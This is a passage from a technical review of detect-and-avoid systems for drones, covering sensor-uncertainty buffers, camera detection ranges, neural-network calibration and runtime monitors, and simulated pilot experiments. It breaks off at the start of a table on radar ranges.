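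Wu and Lee also tested shorter radar ranges, with the smaller error and the computed buffer. The loss of well clear ratio stayed at about 10% when the range fell from 8 nautical miles to 4 and then 3, and rose to 12% at 2. A range beyond 3 nautical miles seems to add little safety for these drones, which fly no faster than 110 knots. They caution that the results may differ for faster drones and for camera sensors.

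### Where extra caution stops helping

A designer could use one or five standard deviations instead of two. In *Applying Sensor Uncertainty Mitigation Schemes to Detect-and-Avoid Systems*, a team from NASA and Crown Consulting tested various settings in more than 80,000 similar encounters. The radar had a range of 3 nautical miles and the larger of the two error levels.

The team measured the severity of each loss of well clear on a scale from 0% (the aircraft stayed well clear) to 100% (a collision). With no buffer, the average severity was 16.2% of what it would have been without avoidance. A fixed horizontal buffer cut this to 8.0%, and adding a 4,000-foot vertical buffer cut it to 6.5%. The computed buffer did about as well as the two fixed buffers together, but only when it allowed for more than three standard deviations horizontally.

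With settings that cautious, the modelled pilot had to act more than twice as often as with no buffer. DAIDALUS also switched too early to recovery guidance, which shows only how to regain separation. It makes this switch when it finds no heading that avoids a conflict, and a very large buffer can block every heading while the other aircraft is still far away. The team wanted recovery guidance to appear no more than 20 seconds before an actual loss of well clear, and the computed buffer met this limit only below three standard deviations.

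The team then combined severity, workload and early recovery guidance into one score. The computed buffer scored best at two standard deviations horizontally and 0.4 vertically, though the vertical setting hardly mattered. The fixed buffers scored slightly worse than this, but better than the computed buffer at any other horizontal setting. The team suggests that the fixed buffers happened to suit this radar's average error, and that the computed buffer might have a larger advantage with other sensors.

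The score gave safety ten times the weight of either other measure, but it penalised early recovery guidance steeply. Exceeding the 20-second limit by 2 seconds carried the same penalty as a 1.6-percentage-point rise in the severity figure. The limit therefore strongly affects which setting scores best. However, other reasonable weights led to the same choice, as did a separate set of nearly 200,000 encounters.

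The choice of two standard deviations also depends on the tracker reporting its errors correctly. The team varied the number of standard deviations but not the accuracy of the reported errors.

### How the results differ between sensors

Jack, Hoffler and Sturdy (2017), in *Mitigating the Impact of Sensor Uncertainty on Unmanned Aircraft Operations*, tested an early version of the computed buffer with three sensors. This version surrounded each track with "phantom" aircraft, displaced by multiples of the reported errors, and DAIDALUS had to avoid them all. They scripted every encounter as a collision course, with the other aircraft coming from straight ahead or from 45 degrees to either side. The drone always turned right, 10 seconds before it would lose well clear.

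The table shows the worst result from 120 runs of each kind, with a 5-degree heading margin. An escalation is a change to a more serious alert. A normal encounter has two escalations, from no alert to a corrective alert and then to a warning.

| Sensor | Worst severity without phantoms | With phantoms | Most escalations without phantoms | With phantoms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radar | 18% | 1% | 9 | 6 |
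| Transponder replies | 97% | 56% | 11 | 17 |
| ADS-B | 10% | 2% | 8 | 8 |

The phantoms helped with every sensor, but transponder replies still gave poor results because their bearings are crude. In one head-on encounter, the first reported position was more than a nautical mile to the side of the true one, and one of the phantoms was about 3 miles to the side. Reporting such a large error accurately shows that the track is unreliable, but doesn't help the avoidance logic choose which way to turn.

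Jack and colleagues also compared heading margins of 1, 5 and 10 degrees. For radar with phantoms, the worst severity was 0%, 0.9% and 6.4%, while the largest number of escalations fell from 8 to 6 to 5. They chose 5 degrees as a compromise. The differences in severity may be due to chance, since each figure is the worst of 120 runs.

Scripted collisions can't be used to measure how often a system alerts when it shouldn't. Theunissen used test encounters from DO-365B, 302 in which the system must alert and 84 in which it must not. The two simple methods alert if the predicted miss distance is below a fixed limit, either the 4,000 feet that defines the hazard or a more cautious 7,300 feet. Theunissen's method uses the reported uncertainty, adjusts its limits to the sensor and the time remaining, and requires several positive results before it alerts. The transponders in these encounters are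 the older, altitude-only type.

| Sensor | Method | Late or missed alerts | Early alerts | False alerts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADS-B | 4,000 feet | 11.9% | 0% | 4.8% |
| ADS-B | 7,300 feet | 3.6% | 19.2% | 4.8% |
| ADS-B | Reported uncertainty | 0.7% | 0.7% | 4.8% |
| Transponder | 4,000 feet | 10.6% | 7.9% | 27.3% |
| Transponder | 7,300 feet | 5.3% | 23.5% | 35.7% |
| Transponder | Reported uncertainty | 4.0% | 3.6% | 28.6% |

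A more cautious fixed limit reduced missed alerts but increased false ones. Theunissen's method largely avoided this tradeoff because it was more cautious only where the data were poor. For ADS-B, it almost eliminated late and missed alerts without increasing false ones. For transponders, it cut late and missed alerts by more than half but added one false alert in 84 encounters. It still alerted in more than a quarter of the transponder encounters that required no alert.

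These results probably overstate the method's performance somewhat, because Theunissen tuned it on the same encounters. Theunissen gives no alert figures for radar. Jack and colleagues' results suggest that radar with a computed buffer performs more like ADS-B than like transponder replies, at least in keeping aircraft apart.

### How far away a camera must detect traffic

Wu and Jack (2021), in *Detect-and-Avoid Surveillance Range Requirements for Electro-Optical/Infra-Red Sensors*, derived the detection ranges for DO-387, the camera standard. They simulated encounters to find the last point at which a drone turning at 7 degrees a second could still stay well clear. They then moved both aircraft back 25 seconds, which gives a remote pilot 15 seconds to consult air traffic control and another 10 to respond if the alert becomes urgent.

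For a glider-sized aircraft flying at 100 knots towards a 110-knot drone head-on, the required range was 2.57 nautical miles (4,760 metres). The two aircraft close at 108 metres a second, so they cover 2,700 metres of this in the 25 seconds, and the last safe turn is at about 2,060 metres.

Camera specialists considered that range too demanding for current equipment. They proposed 2.4 miles ahead, with slightly longer ranges to the sides to compensate. The change leaves about 3 fewer seconds in a head-on encounter. The requirements for larger aircraft, which fly faster but are easier to see, fell from 2.93 to 2.8 miles and from 3.42 to 3.4.

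Wu and Jack tested the change on about 80,000 encounters, of which 20,000 produced an alert. The share of alerts that left less than 15 seconds to consult a controller rose from 29.5% to 31.7%, and RTCA's committee accepted this increase. The rise was larger for small aircraft approaching from within 30 degrees of straight ahead, from 24% to 34%. The glider in the running example belongs to this group, but it closes at only 65 metres a second, so detecting it at 2.4 miles would give 68 seconds' notice.

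The FAA would not accept a range that left pilots no time to consult a controller, and this requirement, rather than safety, determined these ranges. In earlier studies, pilots kept their distance from other aircraft even with short alerts. A longer range would not always leave enough time to consult a controller. When Wu and Jack allowed 50 seconds instead of 25, between 20% and 25% of alerts still came too late, because some aircraft turn towards the drone when they are already close.

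### Height errors, delays and coasted tracks

Serres and colleagues ran their simulations at MIT Lincoln Laboratory to support the FAA's safety assessment of detect and avoid. In one group of scenarios, the drone received data from a ground radar, transponder replies and, in most cases, ADS-B. The risk ratio was about 0.1 for a large, fast drone, 0.2 for a medium one and nearly 0.4 for a small, slow one. Most of the remaining risk came from encounters that would have been safe if the drone had not manoeuvred.

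Height errors were especially dangerous. When Serres and colleagues doubled the ground radar's horizontal errors, the risk ratio hardly changed. When they tripled or quadrupled its vertical errors, the risk ratio rose above 1 in encounters modelled on traffic under air traffic control. Errors of that size can make a level aircraft seem to climb or descend, and the drone may then move into its path. In a separate set of encounters with quadrupled vertical errors, the risk fell when the modelled pilot could only turn. This is a good reason to report height uncertainty separately, because a user who knows that the height estimate is poor can choose to turn.

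Old data also increased the risk. In simulated take-offs and landings, raising the total delay from 4 seconds to 5 increased the risk ratio by about 60%. A single 3-second break in the radio link at the moment of the first warning increased it by less than 25%. The modelled pilot acts on current data after the break, but with a constant delay every decision relies on old data. The simulated system did not correct for the delay by projecting the tracks forward.

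The most direct evidence for labelling extrapolated tracks came from a fault in the simulation. The newer of two FAA trackers sometimes kept radar as its preferred source after the other aircraft had left the radar's field of view. It continued to coast the track, extrapolating the aircraft's position, and DAIDALUS based its guidance on that position, which could lead to near mid-air collisions. Serres and colleagues went back to the older tracker for the radar runs, so the fault does not affect their final figures. A "measured or extrapolated" flag, or the age of the last detection, would have allowed other software to reject the track.

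The trackers may also have understated their errors. Serres and colleagues suspect that some of the high risk ratios arose because the reported vertical error was smaller than DAIDALUS expected, but they did not test this. They found little difference between fixed and computed buffers, but they compared them only with ADS-B, where the choice of buffer matters least because the errors are small.

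Serres and colleagues assumed more accurate cameras than the standard requires. The standard allows a distance error with a standard deviation of up to 12% of the true distance, but they used 3%. At the glider's distance of 2,022 metres, the standard allows 243 metres and the simulation used 61. The glider's invented standard deviation of 153 metres would therefore meet the standard, but it is two and a half times the simulated value.

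Even with these small errors, the fastest drone did worst with a camera, because errors in closing speed grow with that speed. In many of its encounters, DAIDALUS marked every heading or every altitude as unsafe. After Serres and colleagues removed the encounters in which it had blocked every heading and every altitude, the camera's risk ratios were lower than those for airborne radar. They don't describe removing such encounters from the radar results, so the comparison probably favours the camera.

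Serres and colleagues left equipment failures to a separate safety assessment, so their simulations can't show how much a health status message helps. Their radar model tracks every aircraft within its range and field of view, and their camera model uses a constant detection range. Neither model can reproduce the errors a neural network can make, such as missing a nearby glider in haze or classifying a traffic cone as a helicopter.

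## Tests of neural networks' stated confidence and self-monitoring

The computed buffers in those simulations help only if the reported uncertainty is accurate. Engineers can measure a radar's errors on a test range and expect similar errors in service. A neural network's errors depend on how closely each image resembles its training images, so engineers have to test both its stated uncertainty and its behaviour in unfamiliar conditions.

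### Why a score of 0.9 may not mean 90%

For each box, a network calculates a raw score for every class, such as "background", "rotorcraft" and "fixed-wing". The *softmax* function converts these scores to positive numbers that add up to 1. With raw scores of 2, 0 and 0, the first class gets 0.79. If further training doubles the scores to 4, 0 and 0, that figure rises to 0.96. The network picks the same class both times, and the calculation does not ensure that either figure matches how often that choice is right.

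Many detectors multiply two scores, one for whether the box contains any object and one for the object's class. In *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP*, Zouzou, Andéol and colleagues (2025) warn that the product often overstates or understates the real uncertainty.

A network has good *calibration* if its stated confidence matches the actual frequency of correct answers:

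$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{stated confidence} = p) = p$$

Engineers check this by counting. Suppose a detector draws 1,000 boxes on test images, and people then establish which ones contain an aircraft:

| Stated confidence | Boxes | Boxes with an aircraft | Actual frequency | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 400 | 320 | 80% | 10 points |
| 0.7 | 300 | 180 | 60% | 10 points |
| 0.3 | 300 | 90 | 30% | None |

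The average gap weighted by the number of boxes, which engineers call the *expected calibration error*, is 7 percentage points. Chance alone would rarely produce a 10-point gap in 400 independent boxes, where the standard error is about 2 points. But the evidence would be much weaker if the 400 boxes came from ten gliders filmed for 40 frames each.

To be useful, confidence scores need *sharpness* as well as good calibration, meaning they should be as decisive as the evidence allows. 590 of this detector's 1,000 boxes contained aircraft, so a network that gave every box a confidence of 0.59 would be perfectly calibrated but would not help tell aircraft from false alarms.

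Cima and colleagues cite a 2005 study in which neural networks were usually well calibrated, and a 2017 study in which they no longer were, because of larger networks and newer training methods. Engineers can often correct the scores after training. *Platt scaling* does this by fitting a simple correction using a separate set of images. For the detector in the table, it would convert each confidence *p* to its log-odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), multiply by 0.73, subtract 0.21 and convert back. The scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.3 would become 0.80, 0.60 and 0.30, matching the actual frequencies.

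The correction keeps the boxes in the same order, so a traffic cone that scored higher than a glider before the correction still does afterwards. The correction also depends on the conditions in the images used to fit it, so one fitted to images from clear days may be wrong in haze.

### Intervals for distances and positions

A network's estimate of distance comes with no score at all unless its designers add one. One way is to have the network output a standard deviation *σ* alongside each estimate, and to train it with a penalty that depends on both *σ* and the actual error *e*:

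$$\text{penalty} = \frac{e^2}{2\sigma^2} + \ln \sigma$$

If the network places a point 3 pixels from its true position, the penalty is 4.5 for a stated *σ* of 1 pixel, 1.6 for 3 pixels and 2.3 for 10 pixels. Training therefore pushes *σ* towards the typical size of the error in similar images. The network learns to estimate its error only for images like those in its training set.

An *ensemble* is a group of separately trained networks that process the same image. If five networks estimate the glider's distance at between 1,950 and 2,080 metres, their agreement supports a narrow interval. If their estimates range from 1,500 to 2,600 metres, the image is probably hard or unfamiliar. Running five networks takes about five times the computing power of running one, and networks trained on the same images can still make the same mistake.

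*Quantile regression* trains a network to output the limits of an interval directly. To teach the network an upper limit that the true distance should exceed only 5% of the time, training applies a penalty of 0.95 for every metre the true distance is above the limit and 0.05 for every metre it is below. The total penalty is lowest when 5% of the true distances lie above the limit. Cima and colleagues caution that the proof of this assumes perfect training, so engineers must still check how often the interval contains the true distance on new images.

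*Conformal prediction* adds intervals to a trained network's estimates. Suppose engineers have 99 images of aircraft at known distances. They record the size of the network's error on each, sort the errors, and find that the 90th smallest is 240 metres. For each new aircraft, the system reports the estimated distance ± 240 metres. If the new image comes from the same conditions as the other 99, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so it has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest.

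The errors can follow any distribution, and the intervals are valid even for a poor network, though they will be very wide. The main assumption is *exchangeability*, meaning that shuffling the old and new images together would make no statistical difference. Successive frames of one glider violate this assumption, as does a change of weather.

The coverage is also only an average across all images. If 80% of images are clear and 20% are hazy, intervals that cover 97.5% of clear cases and 60% of hazy ones still meet a 90% target. Very high coverage requires many calibration images, at least 99,999 for an interval that misses the true value at most once in 100,000 cases.

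Zouzou and colleagues tried the method on runway detection, where a later program can locate the runway's corners only if the detector's box contains the whole runway. They trained two detectors on 11,546 synthetic images and tested them on a set that included real photographs. The detectors scored 96.9% and 98.1% on the usual measure of overlap. They scored only about 1% on a stricter measure that also required the box to contain the whole runway, because most boxes cut off an edge.

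The team aimed for 70% of boxes to contain the whole runway. With conformal margins averaging 7 to 12 pixels a side, between 73.9% and 77.1% did. The share exceeded the target partly because the method divides the permitted 30% of errors equally among the four sides of the box, which makes the margins wider than necessary when several sides tend to be wrong together.

Boxes that cut off part of the runway in a quarter of images would hardly be acceptable in a landing system. Higher coverage requires bigger boxes, which make the runway's corners harder to locate precisely. The method also calculates its margins from runways paired with a predicted box, so the guarantee does not apply to runways the detector misses.

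*Uncertainty-Aware Vision-Based Autonomous Aerial Refueling* (2026) reports a test with moving aircraft. The team calibrated its intervals on 481 samples from the last metre of seven refuelling runs. On a separate flight, the intervals contained 716 of 790 samples (90.6%), against a target of 90%. The samples were not exchangeable, because those from the same run resembled one another and the test flight used a different controller. The team took a random tenth of the samples from each run to make them less dependent on one another. The result is encouraging, but it comes from one flight, and its 790 samples are far from independent.

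### Stated errors in runway images

Camera-based landing offers better evidence than traffic detection about whether a network's error estimates are accurate, because surveyors know exactly where runways are. In *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System*, Valentin, Katz and colleagues (2025) trained networks to locate a runway's four corners and predict a standard deviation for each coordinate. They used about 10,000 images for training and 1,261 for validation. The network whose uncertainty they examined had an average error of 0.8 pixels and typically predicted a standard deviation of about 1 pixel.

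The stated errors matched the real ones well but were slightly too small. Valentin and colleagues suggest increasing every standard deviation by about 20% for safety-critical use. Without that correction, if errors are normally distributed, a nominal 95% interval would cover only about 90% of cases. Errors would exceed a margin of five stated standard deviations, about what Jamoom's integrity target required, more than 50 times as often as calculated. A calibration curve that looks good near 95% is therefore weak evidence for a claim about one case in a million.

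The test also left out one part of the task, finding the runway, because Valentin and colleagues cropped each image around it beforehand.

Retraining a certified network to state its uncertainty could change its predictions and require a new round of checks. In *From Keypoints to Predictive Distributions*, an Airbus-led team (Klushyn, Rivero Sesma and colleagues, 2026) avoided this by leaving the original network unchanged and adding a small module that estimates the error of each point the network predicts. They first tested the module on photographs of people, where large errors were more common than a normal distribution would predict. In one network, a measure of the gap between stated and actual coverage was 0.060 with a normal distribution and 0.002 with one that allows for more large errors.

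On runway images the normal distribution fitted much better, probably because runways vary less in shape and are rarely hidden. But the calibration became worse when the team converted pixel errors to errors in the aircraft's position. At long range the runway covers few pixels, and the linear approximation used in the conversion becomes inaccurate. The conversion also treats the camera's mounting and lens measurements as exact. A traffic detector has the same problem, since avoidance logic needs the glider's position in metres and a calibrated box gives it only in pixels.

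Klushyn and colleagues tested a neural network on a foggy approach to Charlotte Douglas airport, in conditions unlike its training data. The network failed in several frames, and its stated uncertainty did not consistently increase. They warn that a navigation filter would then give too much weight to bad measurements, and conclude that a separate check for unfamiliar conditions is needed in addition to calibrated uncertainty.

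### Checking a position against known geometry

One such check, *receiver autonomous integrity monitoring* (RAIM), comes from satellite navigation. A receiver that picks up more satellites than it needs can test whether their signals agree. Valentin and colleagues adapted this technique to runway corners. Four corners give eight coordinates, and the aircraft's position and orientation have six unknowns, which leaves two spare measurements.

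The software finds the position and orientation that best fit the corners, then calculates where the corners should appear in the image. It divides each mismatch by its stated standard deviation, squares the results and adds them up. If the total is too large to be chance, the software rejects the whole set of measurements.

To test the check, the team simulated a mistake that the network sometimes makes, placing the far end of the runway 184 metres too close. The totals for these faulty cases were clearly separate from the normal totals. The check can therefore catch a large fault of one kind, but the team reports no miss rate for smaller or more varied faults. If all the corner errors are perfectly correlated, the corners can all be consistent with the same wrong position, and the check then detects nothing.

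The check also depends on calibration. If the network's error estimates are too small, ordinary mismatches look like faults and cause false alarms, while if they are too large, real faults look like ordinary mismatches. Valentin and colleagues prefer estimates that are slightly too large because they expect these to keep the check sensitive, but their own explanation of the formula implies the reverse. Larger estimates give avoidance logic a wider and usually safer margin but can weaken the fault check, so engineers cannot simply enlarge the uncertainty to be cautious.

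Even when a set of corners passes the check, a smaller fault may remain. Beyer Bruvik, Valentin and colleagues (2026), in *Protection Levels for Vision-Based Pose Estimation*, calculate how far off the position could then be:

$$\text{protection level} = g\lambda + k\sigma$$

Here *λ* is the largest mismatch the check could plausibly miss, and *g* is the position error that the worst kind of fault causes per unit of mismatch. The term *kσ* covers ordinary error, with *k* about 4.6 for the team's risk limit of 1 in 100,000. The system determines its health status by comparing the protection level with the largest error the operation can tolerate, and declares itself unavailable if the protection level is higher.

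The team simulated a camera approaching a runway 50 metres wide and 3 kilometres long, with a standard deviation of 1 pixel in each coordinate. The largest errors were along the line of approach:

| Points located and distance to runway | Protection level along the approach |
|---|---|
| 4 corners, 1 km | Over 400 m |
| 20 points, 1 km | About 32 m |
| 30 points, 1 km | Under 26 m |
| 4 corners, 2 km | Over 700 m |
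| 4 corners, 2 km, orientation known from other instruments | Under 140 m |

The extra points help because each one adds a chance to expose a bad measurement. However, the calculation assumes that each point is faulty in 1 image in 10,000, independently of the others. Beyer Bruvik and colleagues note that neural networks have no historical records like those that support satellite fault rates. Fog could also spoil all 20 points at once, in which case the 32-metre figure would not hold.

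Traffic detectors can't easily use this method, because no database gives the shape of an unknown aircraft. A glider with a 15-metre wingspan at 2,000 metres covers the same width in the image as one with an 18-metre wingspan at 2,400 metres. A network's estimate based on the wrong wingspan would therefore still match the image, leaving no mismatch to detect. A second sensor that measures distance would expose the error.

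### Benchmarks and training for traffic detectors

Benchmarks for aircraft detection mostly measure whether a detector finds aircraft. The Airborne Object Tracking dataset, released in 2021 for a competition that Amazon Prime Air helped run, contains 164 hours of flight and more than 3.3 million labelled images. In *AirTrack*, Ghosh, Patrikar and colleagues (2022) used it to train a detector that tracked aircraft at up to 700 metres with a probability above 95% in their evaluations. The glider in the running example would cover that distance in 11 seconds.

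Their main measures include the share of aircraft found, false alarms per image and errors in angular speed, but not calibration. A detector could do well on all of them even if its confidence scores were meaningless. Visibility is poor in only 5% of the sequences, and only 19% of the aircraft are below the horizon, where they are harder to pick out against the ground. A good average could therefore hide bad results under either condition.

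Average error can also be the same for harmless and dangerous mistakes. Suppose a glider is 20 metres above an aircraft, and the avoidance logic would normally make the aircraft descend. The aircraft still descends if the detector places the glider 40 metres too high, but climbs towards the glider if the detector places it 40 metres too low. In *Risk-Driven Design of Perception Systems*, Corso, Katz and colleagues (2022) trained a traffic detector to take this difference into account.

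They calculated how much each possible error would raise collision risk in each situation and added that risk to the training penalty. They also generated more training images for situations where errors would matter most. In simulated encounters, with avoidance logic loosely based on ACAS X, these changes reduced collision risk by up to 37% compared with ordinary training.

This kind of training can conflict with accurate reporting. It tends to bias the network's errors in the safer direction, so they may no longer average zero, as a Kalman filter assumes they do. It also suits the detector to one avoidance logic, and a different user of the same tracks might need the opposite bias. Katz and Kochenderfer, who both worked on the 2022 detector, later worked with Valentin on the runway system, which reports its uncertainty and leaves the user to decide how to respond. That approach seems better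 for a sensor with several users.

### Recognising unfamiliar conditions

Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, sort monitors into three kinds according to what they detect:

| Kind of monitor | What it detects | Example for the traffic detector |
|---|---|---|
| Operating conditions | Flight outside the conditions that the designers specified | The aircraft is flying at dusk, but the approval covers daylight only |
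| Out-of-distribution | Images unlike the training data, within the permitted conditions | Low sun over snow, which the training set lacks |
| Out-of-model-scope | Inputs on which this particular network is likely to fail | A traffic cone that the network takes for a helicopter |

The last two overlap but differ, because a network can handle an unusual image correctly and fail on an ordinary one. Dario and colleagues therefore treat unfamiliarity as only a rough guide to error. They demonstrate the scheme on runway detection and argue for judging all three kinds of monitor by the same safety measures.

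Monitors of operating conditions are the simplest, because height, speed, location and time of day are single numbers that other instruments supply. Image measurements extend the idea to what the camera receives. Cima and colleagues suggest three:

- Brightness is the average intensity of the pixels.
- Contrast is the standard deviation of their grey levels.
- Entropy measures how varied the grey levels are. It is 0 bits if every pixel is the same and 8 bits if all 256 levels are equally common.

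These measurements take little computation, and engineers can easily explain them to a regulator. But shuffling an image's pixels at random would leave all three unchanged. Cima and colleagues therefore also mention the *grey-level co-occurrence matrix*, which counts how often particular grey levels occur next to each other and so reflects texture.

Thresholds are hard to set because contrast and entropy are low both in fog, where a dark aircraft is invisible, and in clear blue sky, where it is obvious. Preprocessing software can also brighten a dark image until it passes the brightness test, but it cannot restore detail that the camera never recorded. The monitor should therefore measure the image before any such correction.

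Out-of-distribution monitors try to measure how unusual a whole image is. A colour tile of 512 by 512 pixels contains 786,432 numbers, far too many for ordinary statistical tests, so most methods first reduce it to a short summary. An *autoencoder*, for example, is a network that compresses an image and then reconstructs it. It learns to do this well for images like those in its training set, so a poor reconstruction suggests an unfamiliar image.

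An unusual summary is evidence of an unusual image, but a normal summary does not prove that the image is normal, because the compression may have discarded the unusual part. This is a particular problem for traffic. A distant glider that occupies 100 pixels makes up 0.04% of a tile, so the reconstruction error depends almost entirely on the background. The monitor would probably miss an unfamiliar type of aircraft against a familiar sky. Other monitors examine the detector's internal signals, which may be more sensitive to the aircraft itself, but Dario and colleagues note that most of them were designed for networks that classify whole images and very few for networks that find objects within them.

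Every such monitor has two error rates, the share of normal images it flags and the share of abnormal images it passes. If it checks one image a second and wrongly flags 1% of normal images, it raises 36 false flags an hour. If 1% of flying time is in unfamiliar conditions and the monitor recognises them 95% of the time, the detector spends half an hour of every 1,000 flying hours in such conditions while its status reads "working". Requiring several flags in a row would reduce false alarms but do little about missed cases, because a monitor that passes one foggy image is likely to pass the next.

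### Missed aircraft and regional monitoring

When a box is uncertain, the system can attach a low confidence to it, widen its error limits or show the pilot a picture. If the network misses an aircraft, there is no box to flag. The calibration test described earlier doesn't count missed aircraft either. The detector's 1,000 boxes contained 590 aircraft. If the test images showed 700 aircraft in total, the detector missed 110 of them, but the calibration error is still 7 points.

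Some monitors look for signs that a detector has missed an object. Dario and colleagues cite one that checks a detector's output over time for objects that suddenly vanish or change class, and another that looks for traffic signs that a road-vehicle detector has overlooked. The first could flag a tracked glider that disappears from the output, but not one that the detector never found. The second is effectively another detector, because it has to find the missed object itself.

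A more practical approach is to report where the detector is likely to miss aircraft. Cima and colleagues propose doing this by measuring separate regions of the image. Measurements of the whole image can hide a local problem. Suppose an image has an average brightness of 120 on a scale of 0 to 255 and a contrast of 30. If low sun saturates a tenth of the image, the average brightness rises only to about 134, and the contrast rises to about 50, which looks like an improvement. Measured separately, the saturated region has a brightness of 255 and a contrast of zero, which shows that it is unusable.

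Engineers would have to translate the measurements into detection performance to make them useful to a pilot or a flight computer. The detector could then report, for instance, that it would probably find a glider at 2 kilometres straight ahead but only at 600 metres on the side facing the sun. A pilot could concentrate on that side, and a flight computer could avoid turning towards it.

Such a report would require extensive testing. To show with 95% confidence that the detector finds at least 95% of aircraft in one set of conditions, engineers need 59 independent encounters without a miss. Testing every combination of three levels of brightness, three of contrast and four distances would take 2,124 encounters. Each result would still be an average for its set of conditions, and a white glider in front of a white cloud could be invisible in a region with normal measurements.

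### The dispute over trusted monitors

Engineers who cannot fully verify a neural network might instead surround it with simpler equipment that they can verify. ASTM's standard practice F3269 describes this approach, known as *runtime assurance*. A trusted monitor watches an untrusted function, and when the monitor detects danger, a switch hands control to a trusted backup. In one of the standard's examples, the untrusted function is a human pilot, and the backup takes over to prevent a crash into terrain.

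Cima and colleagues describe an automated taxiing system in which a neural network finds the runway's centreline. A monitor can stop the aircraft if satellite and inertial navigation place it too far to one side, if a conventional vision program's output conflicts with the network's, or if an autoencoder flags the image as unfamiliar. The designers did not trust the autoencoder enough to rely on it for safety.

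The design suits taxiing because engineers can define danger as a distance from the centreline, measure that distance without the neural network, and usually make the aircraft safe by stopping it, though stopping on an active runway may be dangerous. Traffic detection has none of these advantages. The danger is an aircraft that the detector has missed, and a monitor can recognise that danger only by finding the missed aircraft. The monitor may therefore have to be as complex as the detector, an objection noted in the hazard analysis. An aircraft in flight can't stop, and a backup that turns it away from traffic needs the traffic's position.

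Cima and colleagues compare the architecture to the failures at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl to illustrate how switching to a backup can introduce new faults. Their general point about added complexity is sound, but the comparison is weak because neither plant had anything like a monitored neural network. EASA does not recognise the 2017 edition of F3269 as an acceptable means of compliance.

Daedalean has a commercial interest in this argument because it sells a detector whose approval rests on evidence about the network itself. Its own approach also needs a monitor, because the performance guarantees that Cima and colleagues propose hold only for images from the intended conditions. They therefore include out-of-distribution detection as an essential component and call it a runtime safety monitor. The disagreement is over whether a trusted monitor should allow engineers to develop the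 network to a lower standard. Cima and colleagues say no for now, but leave open the possibility that future work could justify lowering the standard somewhat.

For traffic detection, their position is stronger, because even a perfect monitor would not find the glider. Simple monitors are still worth having for failures they can check independently. For example, the detector should find any aircraft that is broadcasting its position by ADS-B and is well within the camera's range. Missing several such aircraft in a row would be good reason for the system to report itself as degraded, and this check doesn't need a second neural network. It would catch a dirty lens or a failed camera in busy airspace, but it would provide no evidence on a flight where the only other aircraft is a glider without a transponder.

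## Experiments with pilots

An error estimate or a status message helps in a crewed aircraft only if the pilot responds sensibly. NASA has studied this mainly with pilots of uncrewed aircraft, who work at a ground station. They can't look out of a window, so they depend on the traffic display even more than a pilot on board would.

### Bands of headings and altitudes to avoid

Mueller, Santiago and Watza (2016), in *Piloted “Well Clear” Performance Evaluation of Detect-and-Avoid Systems with Suggestive Guidance*, had sixteen US military drone pilots fly four simulated missions each. On each mission they met six to eight aircraft. They had to choose a manoeuvre, agree it with an air traffic controller and return to their route when it was safe. The limits for well clear were those of the first US drone standard, and each mission used a different display:

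- *Information only* showed the other aircraft, their relative altitudes and any alerts, but gave no advice.
- The *vector planner* added an arrow that the pilot could rotate to test a heading. It changed colour if that heading would cause an alert. Coloured blocks did the same for altitudes.
- *Stratway+* marked all the headings and altitudes to avoid with yellow bands, so the pilot did not have to test them one by one.
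- *Omni Bands* also varied the colour and style of the bands to show how serious each conflict would be.

The table counts only losses of well clear for which the team held the pilot responsible. Each display's severity score adds up how close the aircraft came, and for how long, across all losses with that display.

| Display | Encounters that lost well clear | Severity score |
|---|---|---|
| Information only | Just under 20% | 34.4 |
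| Vector planner | About 10% | 30.9 |
| Stratway+ | 6% | 18.8 |
| Omni Bands | 4% | 3.7 |

Even with 70 to 80 seconds' warning, pilots using the information-only display lost well clear in 9 of 36 encounters, compared with 8 of 96 for the other three displays together, so lack of time does not explain the poor result. Some pilots chose a manoeuvre that was too small or in the wrong direction, and others turned back to their route too early. The bands addressed both problems by showing which headings were safe at that moment.

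If Omni Bands were no better than information only, a difference this large would occur by chance about once in 1,000 such experiments. The evidence that bands are better than the vector planner is weaker, with equivalent figures of about 1 in 11 for Omni Bands and more than 1 in 2 for Stratway+. Omni Bands may be better than its 4% suggests, because all its losses came from a flaw in the alerting software, which gave no warning about aircraft that were already moving apart.

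### Why sensor error seemed to do little harm

Half of the pilots saw exact positions and half saw positions with simulated sensor error. Mueller and colleagues found that the error changed neither the number nor the severity of losses of well clear. In the simulations by Wu and Lee described earlier, however, even the smaller radar error doubled the share of encounters in which aircraft lost well clear.

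One reason is the kind of error the NASA team reproduced. They matched the jumps between one measurement and the next, because a pilot can see these on the display. A steady error of 200 metres produces no jumps, so the pilot has no reason to distrust the track. Mueller and colleagues point out that large simulations without pilots are better for measuring the effect of such errors.

The jumps were also small. They averaged 31 feet horizontally and 18 feet vertically, compared with 54 and 36 feet in flight tests. The median horizontal jump was almost the same in both, at 19 and 20 feet, so the real sensors must have produced more large jumps. The alerts also used a horizontal limit of 0.75 nautical miles (4,557 feet), 557 feet more than the well-clear limit. That margin would absorb most jumps of this size.

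There was no such margin in height, and height errors did affect the pilots. Drones and light aircraft often pass 500 feet above or below each other, which is acceptable but only 50 feet beyond the well-clear limit. At a distance of 2,000 metres, an elevation error of 0.44 degrees can hide those 50 feet. Alerts flickered on and off, and pilots manoeuvred to avoid aircraft that were safely separated. In an earlier version of the paper, Mueller and colleagues explain that height errors caused few apparent losses because pilots changed altitude when they saw the flickering. The main count would also have excluded any losses the errors did cause, because the team did not blame pilots for them.

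The experiment was also too small to rule out a moderate effect. Each group of eight pilots flew roughly 200 encounters, whereas Wu and Lee had more than 72,000. The pilots lost well clear in about 10% of their encounters. At that rate and sample size, chance alone could produce a difference of up to about 6 percentage points between the groups, and more if some pilots were consistently better than others. An increase from 10% to 15% could easily have gone unnoticed.

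The two results are therefore compatible. Pilots with good guidance can cope with a slightly jittery track, but the experiment doesn't show that they can cope with the larger or more persistent errors that a camera might make when estimating distance.

### Tracks that appear late

A short detection range had a much clearer effect than jitter. *UAS Pilot Performance Comparisons with Different Low Size, Weight and Power Sensor Ranges* (Monk, 2020) reports a simulation in which nine military drone pilots used a radar with four different ranges. They met other aircraft head-on and from the side, at 100 and 170 knots. Each range was tested in 36 encounters, using the smaller well-clear volume of 2,200 by 450 feet.

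| Radar range | Lost well clear | Near mid-air collisions |
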